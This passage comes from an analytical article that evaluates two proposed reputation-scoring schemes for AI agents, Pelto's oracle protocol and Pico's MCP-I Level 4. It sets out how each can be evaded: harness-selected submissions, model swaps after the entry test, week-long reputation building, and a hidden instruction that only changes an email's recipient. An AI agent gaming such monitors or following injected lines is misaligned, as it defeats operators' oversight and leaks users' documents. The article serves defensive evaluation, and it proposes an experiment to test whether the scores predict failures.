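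NirvanAI, Pelto's company, acknowledges part of this problem. The baseline is the agent's own past behaviour, and the protocol does not define good or bad behaviour, so an agent that has always sent too many files counts as normal when it does so again. If nobody has tested the baseline against real data, operators must present scores as indicators of risk and must not block an agent because of its scores alone.

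An agent with a dishonest harness can build a good score in several ways. The simplest is for the harness to choose what the oracle reads, for example by submitting ordinary emails to counsel and withholding the others. Pelto requires a small computational puzzle with each submission and rejects repetitive text, but these measures target floods of meaningless messages, and a genuine email passes both. Pelto also describes two attacks that the protocol can't fully prevent. An operator can pass the entry test with one model and then use another, or earn a high score in quiet archive work and carry it into a busier and riskier job.

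Honest firms would also give up some confidentiality, because the oracle has to read the text it rates. A law firm, for example, would be sending its correspondence to another company.

Pico (2026), in *MCP-I Needs a Level 4*, takes a different approach and scores what an agent does instead of what it writes. MCP-I is a proposed identity standard for agents that use MCP. Its three existing levels cover who an agent is, who delegated authority to it, and the management and auditing of its identity. Pico, writing for the vendor AgentLair, would add a fourth level with scores for three qualities:

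| Quality | What the score measures | Difficulty for the document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Regular sessions and a stable mix of tools | The same tool can send the lease to anyone |
| Restraint | Moderate use of permissions, with occasional requests for more | It never needs more, which the scheme treats as an anomaly |
| Transparency | An unbroken audit log with the expected events | An accurate log can record a harmful email |

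The consistency score compares the agent's recent mix of tools, Q, with its usual mix, P, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no tools in common. If a normal job consists of one file read and one email, P = (½, ½). When a hidden line makes the agent read 20 files and send them in one email, Q = (20/21, 1/21) and the divergence is about 0.21. A provider that compared single jobs might well notice this. If the hidden line changes only the recipient, Q = P and the divergence is 0.

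Pico starts new agents at a score of 30 out of 100, and after roughly 100 events the score depends mainly on the agent's own conduct. Only 15 events a day count on average, so an attacker can't build a reputation in an afternoon. But seven days of ordinary work would be enough, and an attacker with a particular target may be willing to wait that long. Pico also reduces scores that look too uniform, but a patient attacker could add some harmless variety.

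Pico presents the fourth level as a solution to the gap between time of check and time of use. It shortens the gap, since a score can fall long before a credential expires. But the score is also a check on the past. The proposed credential contains a score and the time the provider calculated it, and services may use a stored copy. At 10:04 the document agent's score is the same whether the next lease is clean or poisoned.

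Drift detection is better suited to changes that persist. If a thief uses the agent's key at three in the morning, or a new model starts opening ten times as many files, the pattern of activity changes and stays changed. In such cases, Pico sensibly suggests that a falling score should narrow the agent's access rather than immediately cancel its credential, because many alarms will have innocent causes.

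Neither proposal gives evidence that its scores predict anything. Pelto reports no experiment. Pico says that AgentLair already runs a version with 13 signals, which shows that a provider can calculate the scores but not that agents with high scores behave better afterwards. Both proposals also have modest standing. Pelto's Internet-Draft was an individual submission due to expire on 6 October 2026, and NirvanAI filed a patent disclosure about it the day it appeared. *ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), another trust-scoring protocol, is also an individual draft.

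A simple experiment could test whether scores predict failures. Researchers could record the scores of several hundred agents, give them all the same mix of clean and poisoned documents, and count the failures in each score band. If agents with scores above 70 failed much less often than those below, a service would have a reason to consult the score, at least for documents like the ones in the experiment. The researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with attackers who had spent a week earning a score of 70, to see whether the result still held.
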